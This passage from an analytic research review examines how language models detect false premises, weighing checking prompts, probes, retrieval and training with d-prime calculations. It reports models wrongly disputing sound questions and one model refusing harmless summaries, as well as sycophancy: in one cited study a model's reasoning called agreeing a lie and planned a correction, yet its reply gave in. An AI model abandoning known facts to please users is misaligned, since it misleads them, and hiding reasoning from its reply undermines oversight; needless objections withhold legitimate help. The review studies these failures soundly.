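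Wu and Yao found that it made little difference whether the candidate answer was 1 or 2025, so the benefit seems to come from the act of checking. Accuracy rose a lot when the candidate was correct and the model didn't know it. Models are apparently better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, which gives some reason to hope they can also recognise a false premise.

However, this kind of check takes the question's premises for granted. The model compares a candidate answer with the conditions in the question, and a false premise is one of those conditions. If a question asked for the population of London, the capital of France, a model checking the answer "nine million" could easily confirm the number without considering whether London is in France. The gains were also much smaller on GPQA-Diamond than on maths, and Wu and Yao suggest that extra reasoning helps less when a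 problem depends on knowledge. Recognising most false premises outside maths also depends on knowledge.

### Reminding a model that a question may contain errors

In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared a plain request for an answer with a hint that the question might contain factual errors, and with an instruction to think step by step. They built sound and flawed questions from the same facts, using 199 randomly sampled items. One false-premise question in their dataset asks why David Trimble won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999, when he won it in 1998.

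The table shows the percentage of replies that another model judged correct. For a flawed question, a correct reply had to correct the error.

| Model | Sound: plain | Sound: hint | False premise: plain | False premise: hint | False premise: step by step | Several errors: plain | Several errors: hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 64 | 12 | 43 | 37 | 19 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80 | 82 | 6 | 23 | 21 | 44 | 66 |
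| Qwen2.5-7B | 77 | 77 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 23 | 34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 59 | 59 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Llama's result is close to what the bias account predicts. The hint raised its score on false premises by 31 points and did no visible harm on sound questions, as if the model already had the facts and only needed prompting to use them. But the hint did not help Qwen2.5-7B on single false premises, and it barely helped Gemma on any kind of error. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma is larger than Llama.

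The models that gained nothing may not have known the relevant facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered 77% of the sound questions correctly, but that doesn't show it could have caught the wrong date, because a model can explain why Trimble won the prize without knowing the year.

Accuracy on sound questions is also an imperfect measure of the false-challenge rate. Llama already got 39% of the sound questions wrong with the plain prompt. If the hint made it wrongly dispute the premises of some of those same questions, its accuracy would not have fallen.

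It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the warning. For single false premises, thinking step by step helped Llama and the larger Qwen nearly as much as the warning did, but the warning was clearly better when a question contained several errors. Thinking step by step isn't a reliable substitute, because it lowered Llama's accuracy from 44% to 31% in a larger test on FalseQA, a benchmark with requests such as naming a seafood that comes from the desert.

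### A test that counted objections to sound questions

Wagner ran a more direct test that measured both the contest rate and the false-challenge rate. The questions came from CREPE, a benchmark built from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. About a quarter of CREPE's questions rest on a false premise. Because the sound and false-premise questions come from the same forum and period, topic and style do little to help a model tell them apart.

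Wagner fixed the hypotheses before giving each of two models 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. With the ordinary prompt, neither model explicitly disputed any premise. The checking prompt told them to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Llama-3.1-8B then disputed 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones, while Qwen2.5-7B disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones.

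Some of the objections to sound questions were plainly wrong. One was that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although it is an antibiotic ointment. Wagner concludes that the instruction "moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge". Qwen behaved much like the students in Sherbino's trial, who reported a second diagnosis at least as often when there was none as when there was one.

The rise from 0% to 74% probably exaggerates how much the prompt changed Llama. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer "in a few words" and allowed at most 24 tokens, compared with 48 for the checking prompt, which left little room for an objection. Wagner's software also counted only explicit denials of a premise, so it would have missed a gentler correction. These problems don't affect the comparison between sound and false-premise questions under the checking prompt, because both kinds were tested under the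 same conditions.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to object

Psychologists have a standard measure of discrimination, called d′ ("d-prime"), for cases like this:

d′ = z(contest rate) − z(false-challenge rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

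Suppose a model's levels of suspicion for sound questions and for false-premise questions form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. If d′ is 0, the levels of suspicion are the same for both kinds of question. Shifting the threshold, the level of suspicion above which the model contests a question, leaves d′ unchanged. A model with a d′ of 1 could therefore contest 50% of false premises and 16% of sound ones at one threshold, or 84% and 50% at a lower one.

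Wagner doesn't report d′, but it can be calculated from the published rates. For Llama with the checking prompt, z(74%) is 0.643 and z(57%) is 0.176, which gives a d′ of 0.47. For Qwen, 0.706 − 0.772 gives −0.07. With 120 questions of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.14 to 0.80 for Llama and −0.42 to 0.28 for Qwen. Llama distinguished false premises from sound ones slightly better than chance, while Qwen showed no sign that it could distinguish them.

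These values don't show whether the prompt improved discrimination, because both rates were zero before the prompt and d′ is undefined when a model never objects. Such a model may be unable to recognise false premises, or may recognise all of them and never mention it.

Another of Wagner's measurements helps a little. Wagner asked the models whether each question rested on a false premise, yes or no, and recorded how likely they were to give each answer. These probabilities yield an AUROC score, the chance that a model gives "yes" a higher probability for a randomly chosen false-premise question than for a randomly chosen sound one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Llama scored 0.65, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.54 on the bell-curve model.

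Llama therefore discriminated about as well with the checking prompt (0.47) as it did on a simple yes-or-no question. The longer instruction doesn't seem to have made it better at recognising false premises. Qwen's discrimination was limited even on the yes-or-no question, where it scored 0.64 (a d′ of about 0.51), and it was worse with the checking prompt.

How readily Qwen objected also depended heavily on the wording. On the yes-or-no question, it tended to accept almost everything, putting the probability that a question was sound at an average of 93% for sound questions and 84% for false-premise questions. With the checking prompt, it disputed more than three-quarters of all premises.

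### Using a probe to decide when to check

If the prompt mostly makes a model more likely to object, one remedy is to use the prompt only on suspicious questions. Wagner tried this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity without changing it.

A model represents each token of a question as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Wagner's probe takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts writing its answer. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Wagner set the weights using questions labelled as sound or false-premise, then tested the routing on different questions.

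On CREPE, the probe's AUROC was 0.73 for Llama and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-7B, moderately better than the 0.65 and 0.64 from asking the models directly. A classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.59, so the probe was picking up more than vocabulary. (On another benchmark, SelfAware, probes scored 0.97 to 0.99. But the word classifier managed 0.87 there, because the answerable and unanswerable questions differ in subject and wording, so most of that success doesn't carry over to ordinary questions.)

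The software sent the 35% of questions that looked most suspicious to the checking prompt and the rest to the ordinary prompt. For comparison, Wagner also sent a random 35% to the checking prompt. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Wagner's rates, with the final column based on the assumption that a quarter of questions have a false premise, as in CREPE.

| Model | Questions given the checking prompt | Contest rate | False-challenge rate | d′ | Objections that are justified |
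|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 74% | 57% | 0.47 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 0.20 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 76% | 78% | −0.07 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random 35% | 27% | 27% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% chosen by the probe | 41% | 16% | 0.77 | 46% |

On 100 questions, 25 of them with false premises, Llama would make about 18 justified objections and 43 mistaken ones with the prompt alone. With the probe, it would make about ten of each. The probe removes three-quarters of the mistaken objections, but also more than 40% of the justified ones.

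The probe still improved Llama's discrimination and didn't just make it more reluctant to object. A system with a d′ of 0.47 could also reach a 14% false-challenge rate by objecting less often, but it would then contest only about 27% of false premises. Llama contested 42% with the probe.

Wagner says this roughly triples the precision of the challenges. That overstates the gain if precision means the share of challenges that are justified, which rises from 30% to 50% if a quarter of premises are false, and from 56% to 75% in Wagner's evenly split sample. Wagner may instead mean that Llama with the probe challenges false premises three times as often as true ones.

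Almost all of the discrimination comes from the probe. An AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.87, nearly the same as Llama's 0.88 with the probe. The prompt turns the probe's signal into a written objection.

A probe is also harder to use than a prompt. It needs labelled training questions and access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have. It is also a weak detector on its own. When Wagner set it strictly enough to guarantee that a model would answer no more than 15% of false-premise questions, the guarantee held for four of the five models, but those four could then answer only 9–25% of the sound questions in the final test.

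### Whether the corrections were right

A model can dispute a false premise and still mislead the user. If it answered the London question by saying that London is the capital of Scotland, the reply would count towards its contest rate.

Wagner therefore compared the replies with the corrections supplied in CREPE, using a program that tests whether one text supports another. With the checking prompt, 74% of Llama's replies to false-premise questions contained an explicit objection, and 39% contained both an explicit objection and a confirmed correction. Another 8% corrected the premise without the wording that Wagner's software counted as an explicit objection, which brings the total to 47%. The total for Qwen was 61%.

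The true figures may be higher, because the program sometimes missed correct replies that were worded differently. But some of the unconfirmed corrections were false but stated confidently. In the same hundred questions, Llama with the prompt alone would make about 61 objections, and only about ten would both address a false premise and be confirmed as correct.

Qwen corrected 61% of the false premises, so it must have known many of the relevant facts, but it disputed sound premises just as readily. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this well. Perhaps the instruction to look for an error led the model to report one whether or not one existed, so its objections were correct mainly when the premise was false.

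### Precautionary prompts for cancer questions

The other test with sound questions used much stronger models. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve the models' results on cancer myths with precautionary prompts. They wrote the prompts with GEPA, which has a language model repeatedly revise a prompt based on how earlier versions performed. They also used MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model discuss a medical case, and added a monitoring agent, an extra copy assigned to be cautious.

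The table gives the published results, with d′ calculated from them. Here the contest rate counts only full corrections.

| System | Contest rate | False-challenge rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, no warning | 41% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, precautionary prompt | 88% | 32% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, precautionary prompt | 68% | 41% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents, no monitor | 2% | 10% | −0.8 |
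| GPT-4o in MDAgents, with monitor | 81% | 65% | 0.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives 80% and 41% as its headline figures, a pair that matches none of these systems.)

Gemini's contest rate more than doubled while its d′ barely rose, as expected from a threshold shift. With 150 sound questions, chance could easily produce a rise that small. The precautionary prompts also reduced Gemini's scores on five other medical benchmarks by 5–15% in relative terms.

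GPT-4o in MDAgents is an apparent exception, with d′ rising from −0.8 to 0.5, but the starting value is hard to trust. So many of the questions were chosen because they fooled GPT-4o that a very low starting score was almost guaranteed, and a change of prompt could easily raise it. Even with the monitor, this system wrongly challenged nearly two-thirds of the sound questions.

These sound questions were unusually difficult because Zhu and colleagues took them from failed attempts to write questions with false premises. In one of their examples, a family worries more about a grandmother with tonsil cancer than about a healthy teenage son. A model might object that teenagers can get tonsil cancer too, which is true but irrelevant. The false-challenge rate would probably be lower for ordinary patients' questions. But GEPA used both sets of cancer questions when it revised the prompts, so it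 could have adapted them to this problem, and Gemini still challenged a third of the sound questions.

A threshold shift can still be worthwhile. If a quarter of patients' questions contained a false premise, Gemini's prompt would raise the number of full corrections from about 10 to 22 per hundred questions, and the number of mistaken challenges from 3 to 24. That may be worthwhile for a patient who believes that her lymphoma is untreatable, because a missed correction could be far worse than an unnecessary one. It probably isn't worthwhile in a general-purpose chatbot, where most false premises do little harm.

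### When the check itself fails

Madiraju tried a prompt that made a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. The share of contradictory questions that the model correctly rejected also fell, from 30% to 5%.

A change in how suspicious the model was can't explain this, because more suspicion should have made it reject more of the contradictory questions, and more trust should not have made it do worse on the answerable ones. One possible reason is that Gemma had to choose a label before it had worked through the problem. In verification-first prompting, by contrast, the check produces reasoning that the model can use afterwards. Madiraju points out that this was one prompt on one model, so it doesn't show that such prompts fail in general.

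In another of Madiraju's experiments, the only task for four models was to check whether the answer to a maths problem followed from a worked solution. Some of the solutions contained an invented fact. Qwen2.5-3B replied with the single word VALID for 148 of 150 items. Like a doctor clicking through the SLOW checklist, the model completed the required step without examining the solutions.

Gemma-4-26B did better, rejecting 29% of the solutions with an invented fact and 2% of the intact ones. Its d′, calculated the same way, was about 1.5, so it could tell the two apart fairly well but rarely objected. A lower threshold for objecting might help a model like this. But Madiraju asked whether the answer followed, not whether every fact had support, so it may have been reasonable for the model to accept some of the solutions with an invented fact.

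### Small models and stronger ones

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, which are far weaker than the models most people now use. Wagner tested the checking prompt on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and warns that larger models may be better at judging which questions to doubt. The largest model in the hint comparison had 14 billion parameters, and the largest in Madiraju's experiments had 26 billion. The stronger models tested, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, date from 2025 or earlier.

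Reasoning models may also respond differently. Telling o4-mini to check flawed maths problems helped it more than the hint or the cancer prompts helped these models, though Li and colleagues didn't test the instruction on sound problems.

A checking prompt can make a model wrongly challenge sound questions, and how often this happens depends mainly on how well the model can already tell them from questions with false premises. If a developer wants a model to contest 90% of false premises, then under the bell-curve model, a d′ of 0.47, like Llama's, would mean wrongly challenging about 79% of sound questions. At a d′ of 1.5, close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's value on the cancer questions, the figure would be 41%, and at 2.5 it would be 11%. The same prompt could therefore work well for one model and badly for another, even if it improved neither model's discrimination.

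## Retrieval and training as alternatives to a prompt

A checking prompt can make a model more likely to object, but it can't supply facts the model lacks, such as that David Trimble won his Nobel Prize in 1998. Wagner used a probe to select which questions received the prompt, which improved discrimination between true and false premises. Developers can also look the premise up in an outside source or train the model differently.

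### Looking the premise up

Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, built a system that checks a question against a knowledge graph before a model answers it. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts in three parts, such as (The Dark Knight, award received, 81st Academy Awards). The system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the question as a logical claim. A question about whether a film was nominated for Best Director becomes Nominated(film, Best Director).
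2. A retriever searches the graph for the facts that best match the claim.
3. GPT-4o-mini reads the claim and the retrieved facts, and answers yes or no on whether the question contains a false premise.
4. If the answer is yes, the software adds a note to the question saying that it contains a false premise. If the answer is no, the question goes through unchanged.

The table shows how often the system flagged each kind of question. One retriever fetched only the closest fact, and the other fetched a connected group of facts. In the middle rows, Llama-3.1-8B made the judgement in step 3.

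| Model and questions | Evidence | False premises flagged | Sound questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, short questions | None | 44% | 27% |
| | Closest fact | 60% | 13% |
| | Group of facts | 94% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short questions | None | 88% | 80% |
| | Closest fact | 80% | 13% |
| | Group of facts | 81% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini, longer questions | None | 2% | 50% |
| | Closest fact | 94% | 27% |
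| | Group of facts | 98% | 53% |

Llama was clearly better at telling false premises from sound questions when given the closest fact. It flagged slightly fewer false premises than it did without evidence, but its error rate on sound questions fell from 80% to 13%. Its d′, the measure used for the checking prompts, rose from about 0.3 to 2.0. The published rates are consistent with a test of only 15 sound questions, so most of the differences in the last column are uncertain, but a fall from 12 mistakes to two is unlikely to be chance. Retrieval also helped on CREAK, a set of true and false statements. The best retriever raised the share of false statements flagged from 73% to 93%, while the share of true statements flagged stayed at about 10%.

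These tests favoured retrieval, though. The short questions came from the same graph that the system searches, so the graph was likely to contain the relevant fact, much as Kämmer's helpful list contained the right diagnosis. The questions also ask openly whether something is true, such as whether Hercules is a cast member of *The Return of the King*, which is easier for models than questions that take a falsehood for granted.

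The effect on the final answers was smaller. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 92.4% when the system added its verdicts, but it also reached 92.4% with a plain warning that the question might contain a false premise. For four of the other five models, accuracy was one to three percentage points higher with the verdicts than with the warning, a difference of one to three questions if this test also had 105 questions. For the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 95.2% with the verdicts and 86.7% with the warning. If the mix of questions was the same as in the detection test, a model that always answered "no" would have scored 86%.

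Qin and colleagues report that their method takes about 0.6 seconds per question on top of the lookup, and it needs no training or access to the model's internals. Maintaining a database that covers whatever users ask about is probably the larger burden.

### When the lookup finds nothing, or the wrong thing

The system marks a question if the retrieved facts conflict with it and otherwise lets it through unmarked, whether the evidence confirmed the premise or had nothing to do with it. A rumour that started last week would pass unmarked, because the system has no label for claims it can't confirm.

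Irrelevant evidence can also lead a system to object to a premise. In one example from Qin and colleagues, the question was whether *The Dark Knight* received an award at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. The retriever returned evidence that the film had won at the 81st Academy Awards, and the system flagged the premise as false. The verdict was right, since the film hadn't won at the Screen Actors Guild ceremony, but the evidence didn't support it, because a film can win both kinds of award. The same reasoning would have led the system to challenge a true premise.

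Supplying facts without a verdict was even riskier for one model, Mistral-7B, whose accuracy fell from 87.6% to 71.4% when it had to interpret the retrieved facts itself. Developers who add retrieval therefore need to test it with missing and irrelevant evidence as well as the right facts.

### Checking claims without outside evidence

DEDUCE, a method from Wang and colleagues in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, has a similar first step but no outside source. It has three stages:

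1. **Detect.** The model splits the question into small claims, judges each one from its own knowledge, looks for contradictions between them, and summarises any errors.
2. **Devise.** In the role of generator, the model drafts a plan for its reply. A reviewer role criticises the plan, and an arbiter role settles any disagreement that remains.
3. **Correct.** The model follows the plan, which normally means pointing out the error, giving the right information and answering the corrected question.

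A model without DEDUCE answered "caviar" when asked to name a seafood that comes from the desert. With DEDUCE, the model separated the claim that a type of seafood exists from the claim that it comes from a desert. It rejected the second claim and replied that seafood comes from aquatic environments.

The table gives accuracy on MisFactQA, the researchers' own set of questions with factual errors. The trained version uses a model fine-tuned on examples of successful checks and corrections.

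| Model | Plain question | A few worked examples in the prompt | DEDUCE, prompts only | DEDUCE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 49% | 61% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Gemma3-12B | 24% | 36% | 58% | 65% |

Gemma's result is the most surprising because a simple hint about errors had barely helped it. The prompted version of DEDUCE supplies no facts about the question, so Gemma must have already stored more of the relevant facts than its response to the hint suggested. Missing knowledge may explain fewer failures than the hint test implied, although the two tests used different selections of questions. For Llama, a few worked examples brought most of the benefit with far fewer resources.

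When Wang and colleagues removed the middle stage, planning, Llama's accuracy fell from 70% to 45%. The model still corrected most of the errors in 70% of its replies, so spotting a false premise apparently doesn't ensure a good answer.

This takes a lot of computation. Judging by the published prompts, a question with two claims needs at least eight separate requests to the model. The trained version needs much less. With it, GPT-4o-mini averaged 90 tokens per reply instead of 28, and its accuracy on MisFactQA rose from 65% to 83%.

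Wang and colleagues don't report how often DEDUCE disputes sound questions, and one of their examples is worrying. The question was what kind of clothing is illegal in the United States, and the correct option was that most clothing is legal except for certain masks. DEDUCE marked the premise that some clothing is illegal as false. The model still chose the right option, but in an open-ended reply it could have told the user that no clothing is illegal.

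Another way to use a model's own knowledge is to ask it the same question several times. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, the audit of Apple's on-device model, describes software that collects five answers to each question and withholds a reply if they disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, the software cut confident invented answers from 75.0% to 2.6%.

On 103 ordinary factual questions, the software withheld 54 of the model's 59 wrong answers but also 20 of its 44 right ones. It also can't show the user what is wrong with the premise, and it takes five times as much computation.

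### Differences between models

The clearest sign that training can change how models treat bad premises comes from BullshitBench, a test created by Peter Gostev. Its second version has 100 nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, a blog post about the test, gives the example of a request to explain "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases. (The pylorus is part of the stomach.)

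Three language models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it or accepts it. The table gives the share of questions clearly rejected, as published by Arena, an AI evaluation company.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Newest model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | – | GPT-5.4: 48% |
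| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, the change came in late 2025, first in Claude Sonnet and then in Claude Opus. The benchmark's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists scores for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 chat, which in May 2026 clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. The strongest current models are newer than any of these.

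A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model accepts most nonsense. GPT-5.5 raised some objection to 73 of the 100 questions, but the headline figure counts only 34. A separate critique, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the test mixes detecting nonsense with a style of reply, because it rewards models for refusing to engage. That seems right, though a partial challenge can still leave a user with a confident answer to a meaningless question.

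Arena concludes that nonsense detection is trainable. Differences in training are the most plausible explanation for the scores, because neither model size nor reasoning time explains them well. Larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, rejected 13% of the questions, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, rejected 78%. Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably help, and it made several model families worse.

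The scores can't show which part of the training was responsible. Anthropic may have trained Claude to reject nonsense, or the habit may have come from training it to flatter users less, or as a side effect of new data. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison that changes one of them at a time.

Because all 100 questions are nonsense, it's also unclear whether Claude became better at recognising nonsense or just more willing to object. If it only became more willing to object, an expert who asked about an obscure but real technique might find it worse than its predecessor.

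The on-device audit compared Apple's model with three others of similar size. Apple's model confidently invented answers to 69.1% of false-premise questions, compared with 26.4% for Gemma-3-4B, 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.3% for Ministral-3B. It also refused 18.4% of harmless requests for summaries, while the others refused none, so it wasn't generally reluctant to refuse.

Training may explain the gap, but the auditors also ran the models differently. Apple's model ran on a laptop and had to answer in a fixed structure, while the others ran on a hosted service, a difference the auditors call a confound. They report how often Apple's model refused sound questions, but not how often the other three did. Ministral may therefore invent few answers because it judges questions well, or because it declines many questions, including sound ones.

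### Training the same model to check premises

A better test of training compares the same model before and after it. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images.

Two models generated the training questions. The first picked out a true detail in a photo and wrote a caption that mentioned it. The second wrote a question that either kept this detail or replaced it with a false one. For a photo of two dogs on a beach, for example, the false version might be "What are the three dogs chasing?"

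Li and colleagues first trained the model on worked answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, a consistent format and sound reasoning. The model's overall accuracy in telling true premises from false ones rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. The share of its false-premise verdicts that were correct rose from 84.0% to 86.2%.

These scores are consistent with a test in which half the questions had false premises. If so, the contest rate rose from about 64% to 70%, and the false-challenge rate fell from about 12% to 11%. The model therefore seems to have become slightly better at telling false premises from true ones (d′ rose from about 1.5 to 1.7).

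DEDUCE's trained version brought larger gains. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on MisFactQA from 30% to 45%, while training on DEDUCE's corrections raised it to 71%. The choice of training data clearly matters, but DEDUCE's prompts had already raised Llama's accuracy to 70% without training.

In both studies, the training and test questions came largely from the same sources, so a model could have learned features typical of those questions and might do worse on new kinds of false premise. Li and colleagues also trained their model to reason about the premise before answering, but they didn't have the original model do the same. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a step that a prompt could have added.

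## Whether a checking prompt keeps working

A checking prompt is only text that the model processes along with the rest of the conversation, whereas training changes the model itself and so affects every conversation.

Software can send the prompt with every question, so it stays available to the model, whereas the McMaster students could forget their seminar. Fatigue and busy wards, which can lead clinicians to skip a check, also don't affect a model. But the prompt could stop working when conversations grow longer, users argue, questions take new forms, or developers replace the model.

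Nobody appears to have tested whether a checking prompt keeps working while measuring both how often the model challenges false premises and how often it wrongly challenges true ones. Most of the evidence comes from studies of related instructions, such as rules about style or warnings against giving in to the user.

### Long conversations

Instruction drift happens when a model gradually stops following an earlier instruction. When a model writes a reply, it gives some parts of the conversation more weight than others, which researchers call attention. The usual explanation for drift is that the instruction gets a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds.

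In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 models kept following a rule over 50 turns. They gave each model the rule at the start, such as not using any pronouns, and had a simulated user ask a series of everyday questions. On average, the share of replies that followed the rule fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, lost at most 12%. The average loss was 38% with three rules at once and 63% when the rules arrived one after another. These results suggest that a checking prompt may fade more when it shares a system prompt with a dozen other instructions.

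When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, compliance returned to about its starting level, even late in the conversation. Compliance therefore seems to depend on how long ago the user gave the instruction rather than on how long the conversation has run.

Unlike these rules, a checking prompt rarely calls for a visible change in the reply. A rule against pronouns affects every reply, but a model may well answer five or ten questions with no false premises before it needs to object. Those replies stay in the conversation and might act as examples of answering without objecting, though nobody seems to have tested this.

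The loss may level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three open models play customers with a fixed goal and compared their word choices at each turn with those of GPT-4.1. The gap fluctuated around a stable level. But the conversations lasted only about ten turns, too few to rule out the slow decline that Canaverde and colleagues found over 50 turns.

Reminders help in both short and longer conversations. In Dongre's experiment, restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns narrowed the gap. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD. Repeating the full description of the student about three times cut drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22–27%. Reminders that a second model wrote to correct specific lapses cut it by 87%. None of the methods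 eliminated drift, and it made no clear difference whether reminders came on a schedule or only when drift appeared.

Training can help too. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method for controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction. The method's effect weakened over ten turns, but adding a few unrelated earlier turns to half of the training examples largely prevented the weakening.

The simplest way to keep a checking prompt working is probably to repeat it next to every question, as Wagner did, so that it is never more than one message old. A stronger remedy is to check each question in a separate first step, where the program can show the model only the latest question. But then the model may not be able to tell what "it" or "that treatment" refers to.

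Users sometimes repeat a false premise without arguing for it. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed 20 models a picture and asked three questions that described it correctly, then seven that repeated the same error, such as calling a train a bus. Some models corrected the error about as often each time, while others corrected it noticeably less often after the first time. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a user who has already been corrected doesn't need the same correction after every question.

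### When the user insists

A model that contests a premise may still abandon its objection when the user disagrees. In an example from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user believed that traffic lights weigh the cars waiting at them. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly replied that the sensors detect metal and held this position for several turns, but it gave in at turn 12. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply left out the correction.

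Tang and colleagues ran 100 such conversations with each model, using false-premise questions from CREPE. A second model played the user for up to 25 turns, adapting its arguments to each reply. The table shows how often the models ended up asserting the false premise themselves. The last column covers only conversations in which the model gave in and its reasoning was available.

| Model | Gave in by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Correct fact still in the reasoning |
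|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | Not available |

These figures include the 2–8% of questions on which the model failed to give the correct fact in its first reply. They apply to an unusually stubborn user who never accepts a correction or runs out of arguments. When fixed scripts replaced the adaptive user, DeepSeek gave in on 20% of questions within five turns instead of 50%. Appeals to emotion weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20–26% for other kinds of argument.

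The last column suggests that a checking prompt would do little at this stage. It is meant to make the model detect an error, but in most of these cases the model had already detected it and needed a reason to keep pointing it out.

Researchers have tried checking prompts. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which measures how many of five turns a model holds the correct position. Its 200 false-premise questions also come from CREPE, and scripted objections follow each one. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet each held the correct position for 2.92 turns on average, and Llama-3.1-8B for 1.45.

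One of the four alternative prompts told the model to be an independent thinker, another to answer as an independent thinker called Andrew, and a third to ignore the user's later opinions and corrections. The fourth combined the second and third. Hong and colleagues found no clear trend on false premises. With these prompts, Claude averaged 3.06 to 3.43 turns and Llama 1.41 to 1.59. Their significance test compared the four prompts with one another, not with the ordinary prompt, so a small benefit is possible. None of the prompts asked the model to look for a false premise, and the score doesn't distinguish missing the premise at the start from yielding later.

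The Andrew prompt worked much better in debates, where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.83 turns to 4.02. In the debates, the prompt told the model which side to defend. With a false premise, the model has to work out the correct position itself, which may be why the same advice helped so little.

Newer models respond more strongly to this kind of instruction. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a system prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy, then simulated conversations with five user messages and five replies. The share of conversations in which the model yielded to or flattered the user fell from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All eight models improved. With the ordinary prompt, 94% of failures came after the first reply, so the accuracy prompt must still have been working later in the conversation.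 This is the best evidence that one instruction can keep working for several turns. However, five replies is short by the standards of SPINE, and many scenarios involved undeserved praise or one-sided advice, not false premises.

The accuracy prompt also made the models' replies colder. In a separate set of conversations, Gemini's replies ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings, or overrode the user's choices, in 41.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third prompt, which asked for warmth as well as accuracy, avoided most of the coldness and still cut the main failure by about half or more in the four models tested. But Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

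A model can also be too resistant to suggestions, because users are sometimes right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an answer suggested by either the user or a source described as reliable. For half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted the reliable source's suggestion in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

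System prompts against deferring to the user had a similar effect within a single model, making it less likely to accept corrections, whether good or bad. This resembles a threshold shift, except that the model becomes less likely to change its answer instead of more likely to object.

None of the models in FIGS became stubborn in this way. They all changed their position when the user produced good evidence. Perhaps the evidence in those scenarios was too obvious to resist. A short note that a source is usually reliable, as in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, is easier to dismiss than a document that settles the matter.

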